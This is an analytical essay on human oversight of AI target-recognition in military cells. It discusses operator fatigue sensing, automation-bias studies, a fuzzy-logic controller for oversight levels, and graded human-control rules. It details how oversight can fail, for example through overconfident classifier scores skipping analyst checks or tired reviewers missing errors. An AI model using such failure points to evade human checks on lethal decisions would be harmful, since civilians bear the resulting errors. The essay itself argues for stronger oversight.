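Physiological signals could provide a continuous measure of an operator's state that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and near-infrared light shone through the skull shows changes in the brain's blood oxygen. A chest strap or watch records heart rate and how evenly the heart beats. Cameras can track blinks, pupil size and where the eyes rest. To estimate an operator's state from these signals, researchers record people during tasks of known difficulty, train a classifier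 on the recordings and apply it to new ones. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used this approach to assess operators' mental workload, combining physiological and behavioural data, including in a simulated surveillance task.

It is unclear how accurate such estimates are outside the laboratory, because no accuracy figure from a working targeting cell appears to be public and simulator results may not carry over. A resting heart rate of 80 is normal for one analyst and a sign of strain in another, so the classifier has to learn each person's usual range. That range shifts with illness, caffeine and heat. Climbing stairs raises the heart rate, a dark room widens the pupils, and fear during a rocket attack changes several signals at once without showing whether the analyst can still recognise a lorry. Rauffet suggests further research on changes over longer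 periods and on teams of several people.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms, because severe fatigue is rare during a normal shift. Suppose software checks each analyst every five minutes for eight hours, and the analyst is badly fatigued at five of the 96 checks. A detector that flags 90% of the fatigued periods and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise about 4.5 correct alarms and nine false ones per analyst, or about 90 false alarms per shift for ten analysts. If each alarm required a second reviewer, the cell would use much of its spare capacity on analysts who were not badly fatigued.

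Wearability adds a practical limit. Analysts may have to wear the sensors for a whole shift, along with a headset and, in a forward position, a helmet. Scalp electrodes shift and dry out, and eye cameras can work poorly with glasses or in bad light. Analysts who find the equipment uncomfortable will loosen it or take it off, and the resulting gaps in the data will probably be most common late in a shift, when the data matter most.

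Workload is also an imperfect guide to the quality of a review, since a bored analyst with a low, steady heart rate may miss more than a busy one. For now, physiological signals can at best prompt a supervisor to check with the analyst. The profile should rely mainly on rosters, queue lengths and planted errors.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even an alert analyst may accept what the machine suggests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each respondent learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by three features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, parts of the aircraft were hidden and the respondent had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The respondent then usually received advice attributed to an AI algorithm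 or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with the least background in AI (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about a technology tend to think they understand it. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them more deferential before longer training makes them less so. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

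Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always an error. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and taking advice may be sensible for someone who can't do the task. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers less often after AI advice than those who got none right (18% against more than 25%). The regression models explain at most about 2% of the variation in switching, so nobody should use a person's AI background to predict how that person will review.

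Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were also young and had attended university. Among the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could verify the answer, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians followed it, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The cadets had also done much better in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. The difference remained after adjusting for this, but the study can't show that military training caused it. The civilians had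 answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The same study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine too readily. That would be a serious fault in a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system. But the 44.4% is probably too high, because the study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, they would have had about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with a correct first answer, and keeping that answer doesn't indicate distrust. The study acknowledges that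 it can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

A more useful result for targeting is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether an AI or a person, was described as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the young civilians. A force wants its analysts to give weight to testing, but this also means that a false or outdated claim about testing could mislead them. A screen that describes a model as "tested" should state the test conditions.

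In all these rounds, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. In a targeting cell, the software usually marks the vehicle and labels it "tank" before the analyst has looked. Sterz and colleagues describe how a figure seen first can anchor a person's judgment and draw attention to the evidence that agrees with it, and they suggest showing the machine's output only after the person has judged the case. The aircraft experiments already did this, so their error rates may be too low for cells where the analyst sees the label first. For image review, a cell could show analysts some crops without a label and ask what they contain. This takes time, so it makes most sense for the most doubtful or most dangerous detections.

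*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

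This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's word to a person's, but weaker evidence that they review well. Suppose participants approved 95% of strikes proposed by officers and 90% of those proposed by the system. They would be more averse to the system's proposals than to the officers', but would still approve nearly everything. To find out whether people catch errors, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many people approve. For the same reason, it isn't obvious that removing the gap was an improvement, although according to the study's abstract, the explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation.

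Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*. One reader, citing the paper's tables, commented there that vengefulness towards the adversary was among the factors that raised approval rates. If that is right, a reviewer's intentions matter as well as their alertness, and a unit that has just lost people may need reviewers from elsewhere. Another reader asked whether participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. They may well have, and the same doubt applies to most experiments of this kind. Shereshevsky himself calls this a single study with clear limitations.

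An Australian Army Research Centre article on simulations that recorded people's actual choices about lethal force questions the common assumption that people always take some account of what an AI system tells them. Surveys of trust are less informative here, because an officer who says they distrust AI may still approve whatever appears on the screen at four in the morning. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a survey from October 2023 that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such answers can still guide the design of training.

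### What a higher level of automation does to the operator

The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of work with software that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Sterz and colleagues regard part of this as rational, because attention is limited and a reliable system seems to need less of it. If nothing bad happens for a while, people develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Improving the classifier can therefore make its reviewers worse, so the operators' profile has to be measured again after each major update.

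Awareness also suffers when analysts receive cropped images of possible vehicles instead of searching a district by hand. They don't learn which farms have tractors or which bridge is down, so they later have less knowledge to help them recognize a plausible mistake. Skills also fade if people don't use them, as some of the Patriot officers' skills did before 2003.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that handing technical and tactical detail to a system would, "in a perfect world", give people more time for questions such as compliance with the law. In practice, a command may fill that time with more targets.

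These effects make the operator's condition partly a result of the oversight level. If a rule lets 700 of 1,000 detections skip re-inspection, the analysts get 70% less practice and will be less ready when snow or decoys make the rule send everything back to them. The rule also concentrates errors in the detections that people still check. In the invented queue, where 100 of the 1,000 detections were false, a rule good enough to be worth using left fewer than 16 errors in the skipped group. The other 300 would then contain at least 85 errors, or more than one in four. People pay closer attention when errors are that common, but they also lose their sense of what ordinary cases look like and may start to reject good detections. Adding a random sample of the detections that would otherwise have skipped the check helps with both the lost practice and the unrepresentative mix of cases.

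*Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University (Annett and Giordano, 2026), describes the effects on the operator at five levels of autonomy. The essay gives no data for its table of these effects, although the table looks ready to use in an operator risk profile. The right-hand column below compares the essay's claims with the evidence described above.

| Level | Effect on the operator, according to the essay | Evidence |
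|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | More information, with analytical control retained | Plausible, but depends on the time available to use the information |
| 2. Advisory | The system's framing shapes perception before the person deliberates | Fits work on anchoring; the aircraft experiments could not test it, because people answered first |
| 3. Supervisory | People hand over mental work and engage less deeply | Fits the experience of Patriot crews |
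| 4. Conditional | Apparent reliability leads people to defer | Fits Lyell and Coiera's review, although that compared levels of accuracy, not of autonomy |
| 5. High | Human judgement no longer operates at the moment of action | True by definition, so there is nothing to test |

The individual claims are mostly reasonable, but nothing shows that the effects arrive in this order or at these levels. An analyst can defer completely to a system that only advises, and the supervisor of a highly automated one can stay alert if the shifts are short and the alarms informative. Annett and Giordano partly accept this, arguing that risk grows when human engagement weakens and not simply because autonomy increases. A planner can use the table as a list of things to look for, but should not assign an operator a risk score just because the system is at level 3.

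### Objections to monitoring soldiers

The most basic drawback of measuring operators is surveillance. Soldiers already accept medical examinations and drug tests, but a sensor that records heart and brain activity for 12 hours a day may reveal illness, drinking or grief as well as fatigue. Soldiers in a hierarchy also find it hard to refuse such monitoring. The best response is to collect less personal data. Rosters, queues and planted errors provide evidence about the work rather than the body, and that evidence is currently better anyway. Until physiological measures have proved useful outside simulators, there is little reason to require anyone to wear the sensors, though volunteers could take part in trials.

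Analysts may also fear for their careers. A force that counts missed errors can rank its analysts, and someone will want to use the ranking for promotion. The force could not keep a promise that these counts will never affect a career, because an analyst who still misses half of the planted errors after retraining should not be reviewing targets. It would be more honest to separate the two parts of the profile. Skill would go on the record, as a pilot's qualifications do. The force would use readings of fatigue and stress only to arrange relief during the shift, keep them out of personnel files and delete them after a fixed period unless there is an inquiry.

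Fewer analysts will admit fatigue if doing so has any bad consequence, even an informal one. Taking a break, for example, could leave a friend with double the work. The force can reduce this pressure by relieving everyone after a set number of hours, so that nobody has to ask, and by letting anyone call for a second reviewer without giving a reason. Both measures need spare analysts, and a unit without them has to limit the number of detections instead. Commanders also have reasons to ignore fatigue, so the record should show when a supervisor knew that an analyst was exhausted and kept them at work.

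Reporting requirements can also weaken human review. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make people more attentive, but that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. If an analyst has to justify rejecting a detection but can approve one with a click, approving is easier. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and rejections would remove this difference.

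The most serious objection is that the profile will help a force to blame operators for bad design. After a strike on a farm lorry, an inquiry could find that the analyst was in the tenth hour of a shift, had missed three planted errors that week and had approved the image in 15 seconds. These facts, though true, would make it easy to overlook that the screen showed only a cropped image and that 200 images were waiting. Kahn and colleagues also argue that if a military instructs its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up and not from an individual's bias.

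Good outcomes can hide the same fault. An essay published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, imagines an officer who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike, with no doctrine for the situation, and who invents a process on the spot. The strike goes well, and a record of the officer's performance would show a success, although the essay treats it as luck.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by users together, in the way the services already report mishaps. This is a good model because it requires an investigator to look at both. It works only if people can report their own mistakes without punishment in ordinary cases, and a force may find that hard to guarantee when civilians have died. The four conditions also give the analyst a defence. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for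 reducing a risk only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Each entry about the analyst should therefore also record what they could see, how long they had and whether they could have stopped the strike.

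## Writing the rule that turns the two assessments into an oversight level

A cell that has assessed its software and its analysts still needs a rule for acting on the results. Suppose the classifier seems to be wrong about one detection in ten and the analyst is in the ninth hour of a shift. Someone must decide whether the analyst looks at the next detection, how closely, and what happens if nobody on duty is fit to look. With thousands of detections, software has to apply the rule, so people must write it in advance. Lowrance and colleagues presented a controller for this purpose at a defence-sensing conference in Orlando in 2022. They described it in enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic but had not run an experiment with it.

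### A controller with two inputs

For each detection, the controller takes two numbers between 0 and 100. AI confidence is the classifier's score as a percentage. The commander's risk tolerance is set with a knob, and a lower setting calls for more human control. Lowrance and colleagues considered letting commanders adjust the classifier's confidence threshold directly, but thought commanders would not find it intuitive to relate a threshold to the risk they were accepting. The knob will usually stay at one setting for some time while confidence varies from target to target, so two detections a minute apart can get different oversight levels.

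A simple rule would use fixed cut-offs to sort each number into low, moderate or high. Pfaff and colleagues, who describe the same controller, give an example in which 32 is low and 34 is moderate, so a trivial difference changes the category. Fuzzy logic, an engineering method for writing control rules in everyday terms, lets a number belong partly to two categories. A tolerance of 33 can be half low and half moderate, and a slightly higher one is less low and more moderate.

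The two inputs have three categories each, which gives nine combinations, and the designer writes one rule for each combination. The controller calculates how strongly each rule applies, averages the results and selects one of three processes.

| Result | What people must check |
|---|---|
| Maximum involvement | The output of every step, before the target moves to the next one |
| Moderate involvement | The classification, if its confidence misses a strict threshold; the clearance of the strike, if its estimated risk misses another; the final authorisation |
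| Minimum involvement | Only the final authorisation |

A person gives the final authorisation in all three processes. The moderate process is closer to the minimum than its name suggests, because a detection that meets both thresholds gets no extra human check. The classifier's score is therefore used twice, first to choose the process and again within the moderate one.

Lowrance and colleagues mention two further inputs that a designer could add: the software's choice of weapon and the likelihood of harm to civilians or friendly troops. They use only two inputs to make the idea easier to illustrate, since four inputs with three categories each would need 81 rules. But without an input for likely harm, a tank in an empty field and a tank beside a clinic go through the same process if their scores are equal, unless the commander turns the knob between the two engagements.

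### The example of 33 and 66

In the paper's example, the commander's tolerance is 33 and the AI's confidence is 66. The tolerance has a membership of 0.5 in both low and moderate, and the confidence has a membership of 0.5 in both moderate and high, so four of the nine rules apply. The controller multiplies the two memberships to find each rule's strength, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all four.

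Each rule also has a result of 0 (minimum involvement), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (maximum). The paper's text states only three of the nine rules. The other six in each column below are assumptions, which show how much depends on who fills in the table.

| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Symmetric table | Cautious table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 (stated) | 1 (stated) |
| Low | Moderate | 1 | 1 |
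| Low | High | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 (stated) | 0.5 (stated) |
| Moderate | High | 0 | 0.5 |
| High | Low | 0.5 | 1 |
| High | Moderate | 0 | 0.5 |
| High | High | 0 (stated) | 0 (stated) |

For moderate or high confidence combined with low or moderate tolerance, the averages are:

Symmetric: 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.50

Cautious: 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.75

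A result below 0.25 selects the minimum process, a result above 0.75 selects the maximum, and anything from 0.25 to 0.75 selects the moderate one. Both tables therefore give moderate involvement, but the cautious table's result is at the very edge of that range. The paper also allows the designer to use the smaller of the two memberships instead of their product. Each rule then has a weight of 0.5, and the weighted average stays the same.

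At that edge, the controller has the hard cut-off that fuzzy logic was meant to avoid. If the change from low to moderate tolerance runs evenly from 23 to 43, then with the cautious table a tolerance of 34 gives 0.725 and the moderate process, while 32 gives 0.775 and the maximum process. With the symmetric table, both tolerances give the moderate process. Some hard edge is unavoidable, because a staff can follow only one process for each target. Fuzzy logic makes the position of the edge depend on both inputs together, which is a modest benefit. Whoever approves the controller should ask for a map showing which process each pair of inputs leads to, since the nine rules don't make the edges obvious.

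### When the score is too high

For simplicity, Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the same categories could serve for both inputs. This works as an illustration but would be dangerous in use. If the scores are calibrated, a confidence of 66 means that about one detection in three is wrong, yet the example places it halfway into the "high" category. If the change from moderate to high runs from 56 to 76, a classifier that is wrong about a quarter of the time is rated almost entirely "high". In the invented queue of 1,000 detections, skipping the analysts made sense only if fewer than 2.3% of the skipped detections were wrong, so "high" would have to begin at about 98. The designer should set the categories according to the error rate the operation can tolerate.

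An overconfident classifier makes matters worse. Suppose that in snow the software scores a group of detections at 0.90 but is right about only 60% of them, and the commander's tolerance is 50, which is fully moderate. With the symmetric table, a confidence of 90 gives a result of 0 and the minimum process. The true accuracy of 60 would have given 0.40 and the moderate process. Of 1,000 such detections, 400 are wrong, rather than the 100 implied by the scores, and all 1,000 go straight to the officers who authorise strikes.

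The cell may not notice the errors, because the commander's setting has not changed and the scores look as good as they did in summer. Analysts might have seen the errors, but the controller has just stopped sending them these detections. The moderate process would also offer little protection if a score of 0.90 meets its threshold.

A safer input is the lowest accuracy consistent with recent checked cases. If the staff have checked 130 random detections from similar conditions and found no errors, they can enter about 98. If they have checked none since the snow fell, they should enter zero. The cautious table then gives maximum involvement at every setting of the knob, while the symmetric table would still give only moderate involvement at a high tolerance.

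### The reviewer's condition

Lowrance and colleagues compare their controller with driver-assistance systems, in which the human takes over when the software loses confidence. This works only if the driver is awake. Their controller likewise sends doubtful detections to people, but it has no input for those people's condition.

In another invented batch, 50 of 1,000 detections are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors removes 40 and leaves 10. A tired reviewer who catches 30% removes 15 and leaves 35. The controller would report maximum involvement in both cases. More generally:

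errors left = detections × error rate × (1 − share of errors reviewed × catch rate)

The share reviewed and the catch rate matter equally, but the controller adjusts only the share. Suppose a rule sends the reviewer only the 400 most doubtful detections, which contain 35 of the 50 errors. A rested reviewer catches 28 of them, leaving 22 errors in the whole batch. This is a lower oversight level than a full check by the tired reviewer, but it lets through 13 fewer errors.

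Pfaff, one of the controller's designers, has since moved towards this view. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he still considers reliability a fair standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can verify its output and retrain it. But he also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, which fits the evidence on learned carelessness. If a better classifier cut the errors from 50 to 20, but its reviewer relaxed and caught 40% of them instead of 80%, 12 errors would remain, compared with 10 before. These figures are also invented, and nobody has shown that a targeting cell would lose this much attention. They show why a rule that reduces checking when confidence is high should also include a measured catch rate.

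The officer who authorises the strike is also a reviewer, and Lowrance and colleagues rely on that officer as a failsafe when they argue for relaxing earlier checks. If a rested analyst misses 10 of 50 errors and the officer catches half of those, 5 remain. Without the analyst, the same officer leaves 25. The officer's catch rate may also fall if officers assume that someone has already checked. An article in War on the Rocks cites a finding that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, though it adds that the link between safeguards and risk-taking later proved less simple. If there is no analyst and an officer who trusts the earlier steps catches only 20% of the errors, 40 remain. The rule therefore also needs a catch rate for the final check, measured with planted errors that have bypassed the analysts.

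Lowrance and colleagues also suggest replacing the written rules with software that learns how much checking to request. Its reward or penalty would depend on whether a person had to correct its past decisions. An exhausted analyst who corrects nothing would then teach the software that less checking is needed. The training would have to use cases with known answers to avoid this.

### Overload and doubt

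Adding the operator's condition as a third input with three categories raises the number of rules from nine to 27. The designer then has to decide what the rules for a tired analyst should do. As in a cockpit, the designer has reason to give the machine more of the work when the operator is overloaded and less when the machine's reliability is in doubt. A targeting cell can face both problems at once, for example when snow makes the classifier unreliable and its false detections overload the analysts.

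The example below puts numbers on the four combinations of system and crew. A good system makes 10 errors in 1,000 detections and a poor one makes 200. A fit crew catches 80% of errors and a tired crew catches 30%.

| System and crew | Errors left with no analyst check | Errors left after a full check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, fit crew | 10 | 2 | Some detections may skip the check, within the oversight minimum and the commander's limit |
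| Good system, tired crew | 10 | 7 | The same detections may skip it; give the crew fewer images and arrange relief |
| Poor system, fit crew | 200 | 40 | Check everything, and have a second person check what the first accepts |
| Poor system, tired crew | 200 | 140 | Slow down, stop, or bring in another crew |

Only evidence that the system is good justifies letting a detection skip the check, even when the crew's fatigue also seems to favor fewer checks. The same detections may skip it whether the crew is fresh or tired. Fatigue does make the check less valuable, since a tired crew that looks at all 1,000 detections removes only three errors. Its remaining attention is better used on the most doubtful images.

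When the system is poor and the crew is fit, a full check still leaves 40 errors, four times as many as the good system makes with no check, so even the maximum oversight level may not be enough. A second fit reviewer would reduce the 40 errors to 8 if the two reviewers made independent mistakes, but that assumption is optimistic because an excavator that looks like a tank may fool both.

When the system and the operator are both in poor condition, no oversight level gives an acceptable result. If the force will accept 20 remaining errors per 1,000, reaching that level would take seven tired reviewers in a row, even if their mistakes were independent. Slowing down helps if the analysts miss errors because they have too little time per image, but it won't restore someone who has been awake for 20 hours. If no fresh crew is available to take over, the cell should stop nominating targets from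 this source. Stopping leaves enemy launchers in action, so the rule should name the person who decides and let that person reopen the source when a fresh crew arrives. Crews under missile attack cannot simply stop, so commanders have to settle arrangements for them beforehand.

The conflict largely disappears if the two assessments control different things. The system's error rate and the possible harm should determine which detections need a check, and the crew's condition should determine how many it can check in an hour. For example, the rule may require 150 checks an hour. Three fresh analysts can each do 60 properly, so they keep up. Late in the shift they can each do only 40, so 30 detections an hour have to wait. The supervisor can call in another analyst, narrow the search or accept the delay, but the required number of checks must not be reduced to the 120 that the tired crew can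 do.

### Averaging or the worst input

Combining the two assessments into a single score, as many designers would, can hide whether the problem lies with the system, the crew or both. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent), the average is 0.5 for a system at 0.9 with a crew at 0.1, a system at 0.1 with a crew at 0.9, and a system and crew both at 0.5. Each of these situations calls for a different response.

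The controller averages the results of rules, not the inputs themselves, so its behaviour depends on the rule table. In the symmetric table, high risk tolerance offsets low confidence, giving moderate involvement. The moderate process would probably still send the classification to an analyst, because a low score falls below its threshold, but it would not require anyone to check the choice of weapon. The cautious table is exactly a worst-input rule, in which each input sets a level of involvement and the higher level applies. Low confidence therefore leads to maximum involvement however much risk the commander accepts.

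Worst-input rules trigger stricter checks more often as inputs are added. If each input is poor 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three is poor 27% of the time and at least one of five is poor 41% of the time. Some of those poor readings will be false alarms, and each adds to the analysts' queue. A designer who keeps adding inputs for safety can end up requiring a full check for much of the day, which leaves the adaptive rule with little advantage over a fixed full check.

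The worst-input rule also fails when the crew's condition is the worst input, because it gives tired analysts more to check. It suits the evidence about the system and the possible harm, because a good value on one cannot make up for a bad value on the other.

Averaging is still useful for several measurements of the same quantity. Pfaff and colleagues suggest running more than one model at once, either to increase confidence or to detect errors. If three models estimate the probability that the same vehicle is a tank, combining their estimates is reasonable, provided that someone looks at the image when the estimates differ sharply.

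### Rules that start from strict control

Another kind of rule makes full human control the default and lists the conditions under which people may do less. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale and specify which uses they would allow at each level.

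| Level | Division of work | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance; places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can abort | Purely defensive weapons, such as shields against incoming rockets |
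| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | None, unless the limits of area and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

The exceptions are if-then rules like the controller's, but their conditions concern the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Loitering over an area, learning and operating in swarms all make a weapon less predictable and move the level back towards 1 or 2. At level 3, the person has to determine whether anything on the ground has changed since planning if the target was planned, or, in a desert, whether civilians really are absent and whether anyone there is wounded or surrendering.

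Amoroso and Tamburrini's example of a borderline weapon is the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box drawn by an operator. They would not make an exception for this mode, because the missile picks the target. An early version that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance that would let a person select the target. By contrast, a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks counts as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has chosen that line.

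Every process in the controller ends with a human authorisation, so none goes beyond level 3. The minimum process fits level 3 best, since software has found the target, chosen the weapon and cleared the strike before an officer sees it. Under the graded rules, that would be acceptable for planned targets or in empty terrain. For a vehicle that turns up near a village, the force would have to return to level 1 or 2. A force could try to avoid this by calling the officer's queue a list of suggestions, but that label would be accurate only if the officer chose among alternatives rather than approving whatever came next.

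The two proposals also differ on speed. Lowrance and colleagues treat the time people need as a bottleneck. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about wars that speed up beyond anyone's control, so they see an advantage in strict control, which ties the pace of attacks to human thinking and reaction times. The choice between these views affects which errors a rule is built to avoid, though it doesn't settle what one cell should do today. The controller can set too little checking when its inputs are wrong. The graded rules default to strict control, so they avoid this error when nobody has supplied any inputs.

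Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, justify the default by uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave, and would allow exceptions only by international agreement. States show little sign of negotiating a list of exceptions, so for now a force that wants to use this structure has to write its own. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a similar position, prohibiting weapons with no human in or on the loop and accepting some supervised weapons under restrictive conditions.

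The main gap in the graded rules is that they don't require measuring how well the classifier and the operator are performing. The absence of civilians in a desert makes an error less harmful but doesn't make the classifier more accurate, and friendly vehicles may be there. The 2019 report requires good training and displays that operators can understand, but it has no provision for an operator who becomes exhausted over the course of a day. A force could keep the strict default and the stated exceptions, and add to each exception's conditions the classifier's measured error rate and the measured rate at which the operator catches those errors.

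### Who bears the risk when the commander turns the knob

An obvious objection to the commander's risk tolerance is that raising it gains time for friendly troops, while much of the added risk falls on civilians who have no say. In the symmetric table, a confidence of 66 and a tolerance of 90 give a result of 0, which means the detection skips every check except the last. If the scores are calibrated, about a third of detections at that confidence are wrong.

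Lowrance and colleagues intend a different use. They expect commanders to choose a low tolerance in a counter-insurgency or a crowded city, and a high one in open terrain or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. But the controller does not enforce this. If the enemy is about to overrun troops in a village, the village suggests a low tolerance and the danger to the troops suggests a high one, and the commander has only one setting to account for both.

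*Trusting AI* makes most of the arguments the designers would probably give in reply. Deciding how much risk to accept is already the commander's job, and Pfaff and colleagues argue that the interface makes commanders accountable for the accuracy of their risk assessments. A knob setting is also easier to record than a general sense of urgency. An officer still authorises every strike. The classifier could learn to recognise protected objects, so that a result like "80 percent tank; 10 percent school bus" prompts closer scrutiny even when the score for "tank" is within the commander's tolerance. Pfaff and colleagues also suggest judging the system by whether it does less harm than a process run only by people.

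The argument from accountability is the most persuasive part of this reply, but the knob as designed cannot support it. A setting of 70 has no unit, so an inquiry could not determine whether it was accurate. A commander can also assess a risk correctly and still accept too much of it.

If the scores in the school-bus example were calibrated, about five of 50 such strikes would hit a bus. The system can give the warning only if it has a class for school buses, and Pfaff and colleagues concede that the necessary data may be beyond the resources available. In that case, they want commanders to account for the possibility of illegitimate targets in their own assessment, so the knob setting would again have to reflect that risk.

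A comparison with a human-only process is fair only if it counts total harm. If people alone make 100 strikes with a 4% error rate, they hit four wrong targets. A faster process that makes 300 strikes with a 2% error rate hits six. The extra strikes may have military value that justifies them, but the lower error rate alone does not show that civilians are safer.

The oversight level determines how much supervision a single target gets, and Pfaff and colleagues describe less supervision as bringing speed "at the cost of more risk". They also call the choice between speed and meaningful human control a false dilemma, because AI performs better when people interact with it, but this may hold over months, as corrections improve the model, rather than for a single target.

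Giving the tolerance a unit would answer part of the objection. The commander could set how many false detections per 1,000 may reach the officers, instead of choosing a number from 0 to 100. Suppose a batch of 1,000 detections contains 50 errors, with 7 among the best 700 detections and 43 among the other 300. If the 700 skip the analysts and a fit crew catches 80% of the errors among the 300, about 16 errors get through. That is within a limit of 20 but exceeds a limit of 10, which a full check by the same crew would just meet. If the crew tires and catches only 30%, the selective check leaves about 37 errors and a full check leaves 35. No oversight level then meets either limit, so the software has to alert the supervisor to stop the work or change the crew.

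Giving the limit a unit doesn't make it fair for one group to accept a risk for another. The commander should therefore be able to adjust the limit only where a current estimate shows hardly any civilians, and a higher authority should set the maximum. The limit should also depend on the area where the target is, whichever headquarters handles it. Lowrance and colleagues want busy cells to pass targets to other headquarters, and if each commander's own limit applied, a detection could go without a check because it was passed to a commander who accepts more risk.

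Troops about to be overrun in a village would be little worse off under this restriction, because staff can move the attackers to the front of the queue, where the analyst's check takes about a minute. Sometimes soldiers will die because of that minute, and a force should admit this when it writes the rule. But the delay does much less harm than the long wait in the queue that was the original reason for skipping the check.

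### A rule for the vehicle detections

For the cell that searches satellite images for vehicles, a rule along these lines could fit on one page. The figures are examples.

1. If civilians may be within the area that the weapon endangers, or nobody has a current estimate, an analyst checks the detection.
2. If recent checked cases in similar conditions leave open an error rate above 2.3%, or there are no such cases, an analyst checks the detection.
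3. If neither condition applies and the commander has opened the exception for that area, the detection may skip the analyst, except for a random one in twenty. An analyst who is free checks it anyway.
4. If more detections need a check than the analysts can handle properly, the rest wait, with the most urgent first.
5. If the crew's catch rate or hours awake cross a set limit, the supervisor stops the flow until another crew takes over.

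The vehicle under the trees scored 0.95, but there were houses nearby and the error rate was unknown. The rule's first two conditions each require an analyst to look at the vehicle, and if the only analyst has been awake for 20 hours, the vehicle must wait for someone else under the fifth. The high score makes no difference. The two-input controller, given a confidence of 95 and a tolerance of 70, would have selected the minimum process under either table, so the first person to examine the vehicle would have been the officer deciding whether to strike it.

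## Changing the oversight level during an operation

The level of oversight required for vehicle detections can change in the middle of a shift. Suppose snow begins to fall at one in the afternoon, after a clear morning in which most detections skipped the analysts, and the staff notice at two. Every new detection now needs a check, but the analysts have barely looked at the district since breakfast. Detections from the first hour of snow have already gone to the officers who authorise strikes. Even if the oversight level was right in the morning and after two, those detections could include a farm lorry mistaken for a military vehicle.

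### Who may change the level

The reasons for changing the oversight level may come from software, the people doing the checks or the commander. Software can detect that a satellite image was taken at an angle beyond the limit. An analyst may see that the "tanks" in one village never leave tracks in the mud. The commander may know that the fighting will reach a town by evening. Any of them should be able to raise the oversight level immediately, without approval.

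Lowering the level of oversight needs more care than raising it, because a mistaken reduction removes the check that would have revealed the mistake. A commander or a named deputy should therefore confirm each reduction, and an analyst's fatigue is never a reason to reduce oversight.

Each increase in oversight should be recorded with its reason, and the level should be reduced only when none of the recorded reasons still applies. Otherwise, a run of high confidence scores could lower the level despite an analyst's warning about decoys, which the enemy built to produce high scores.

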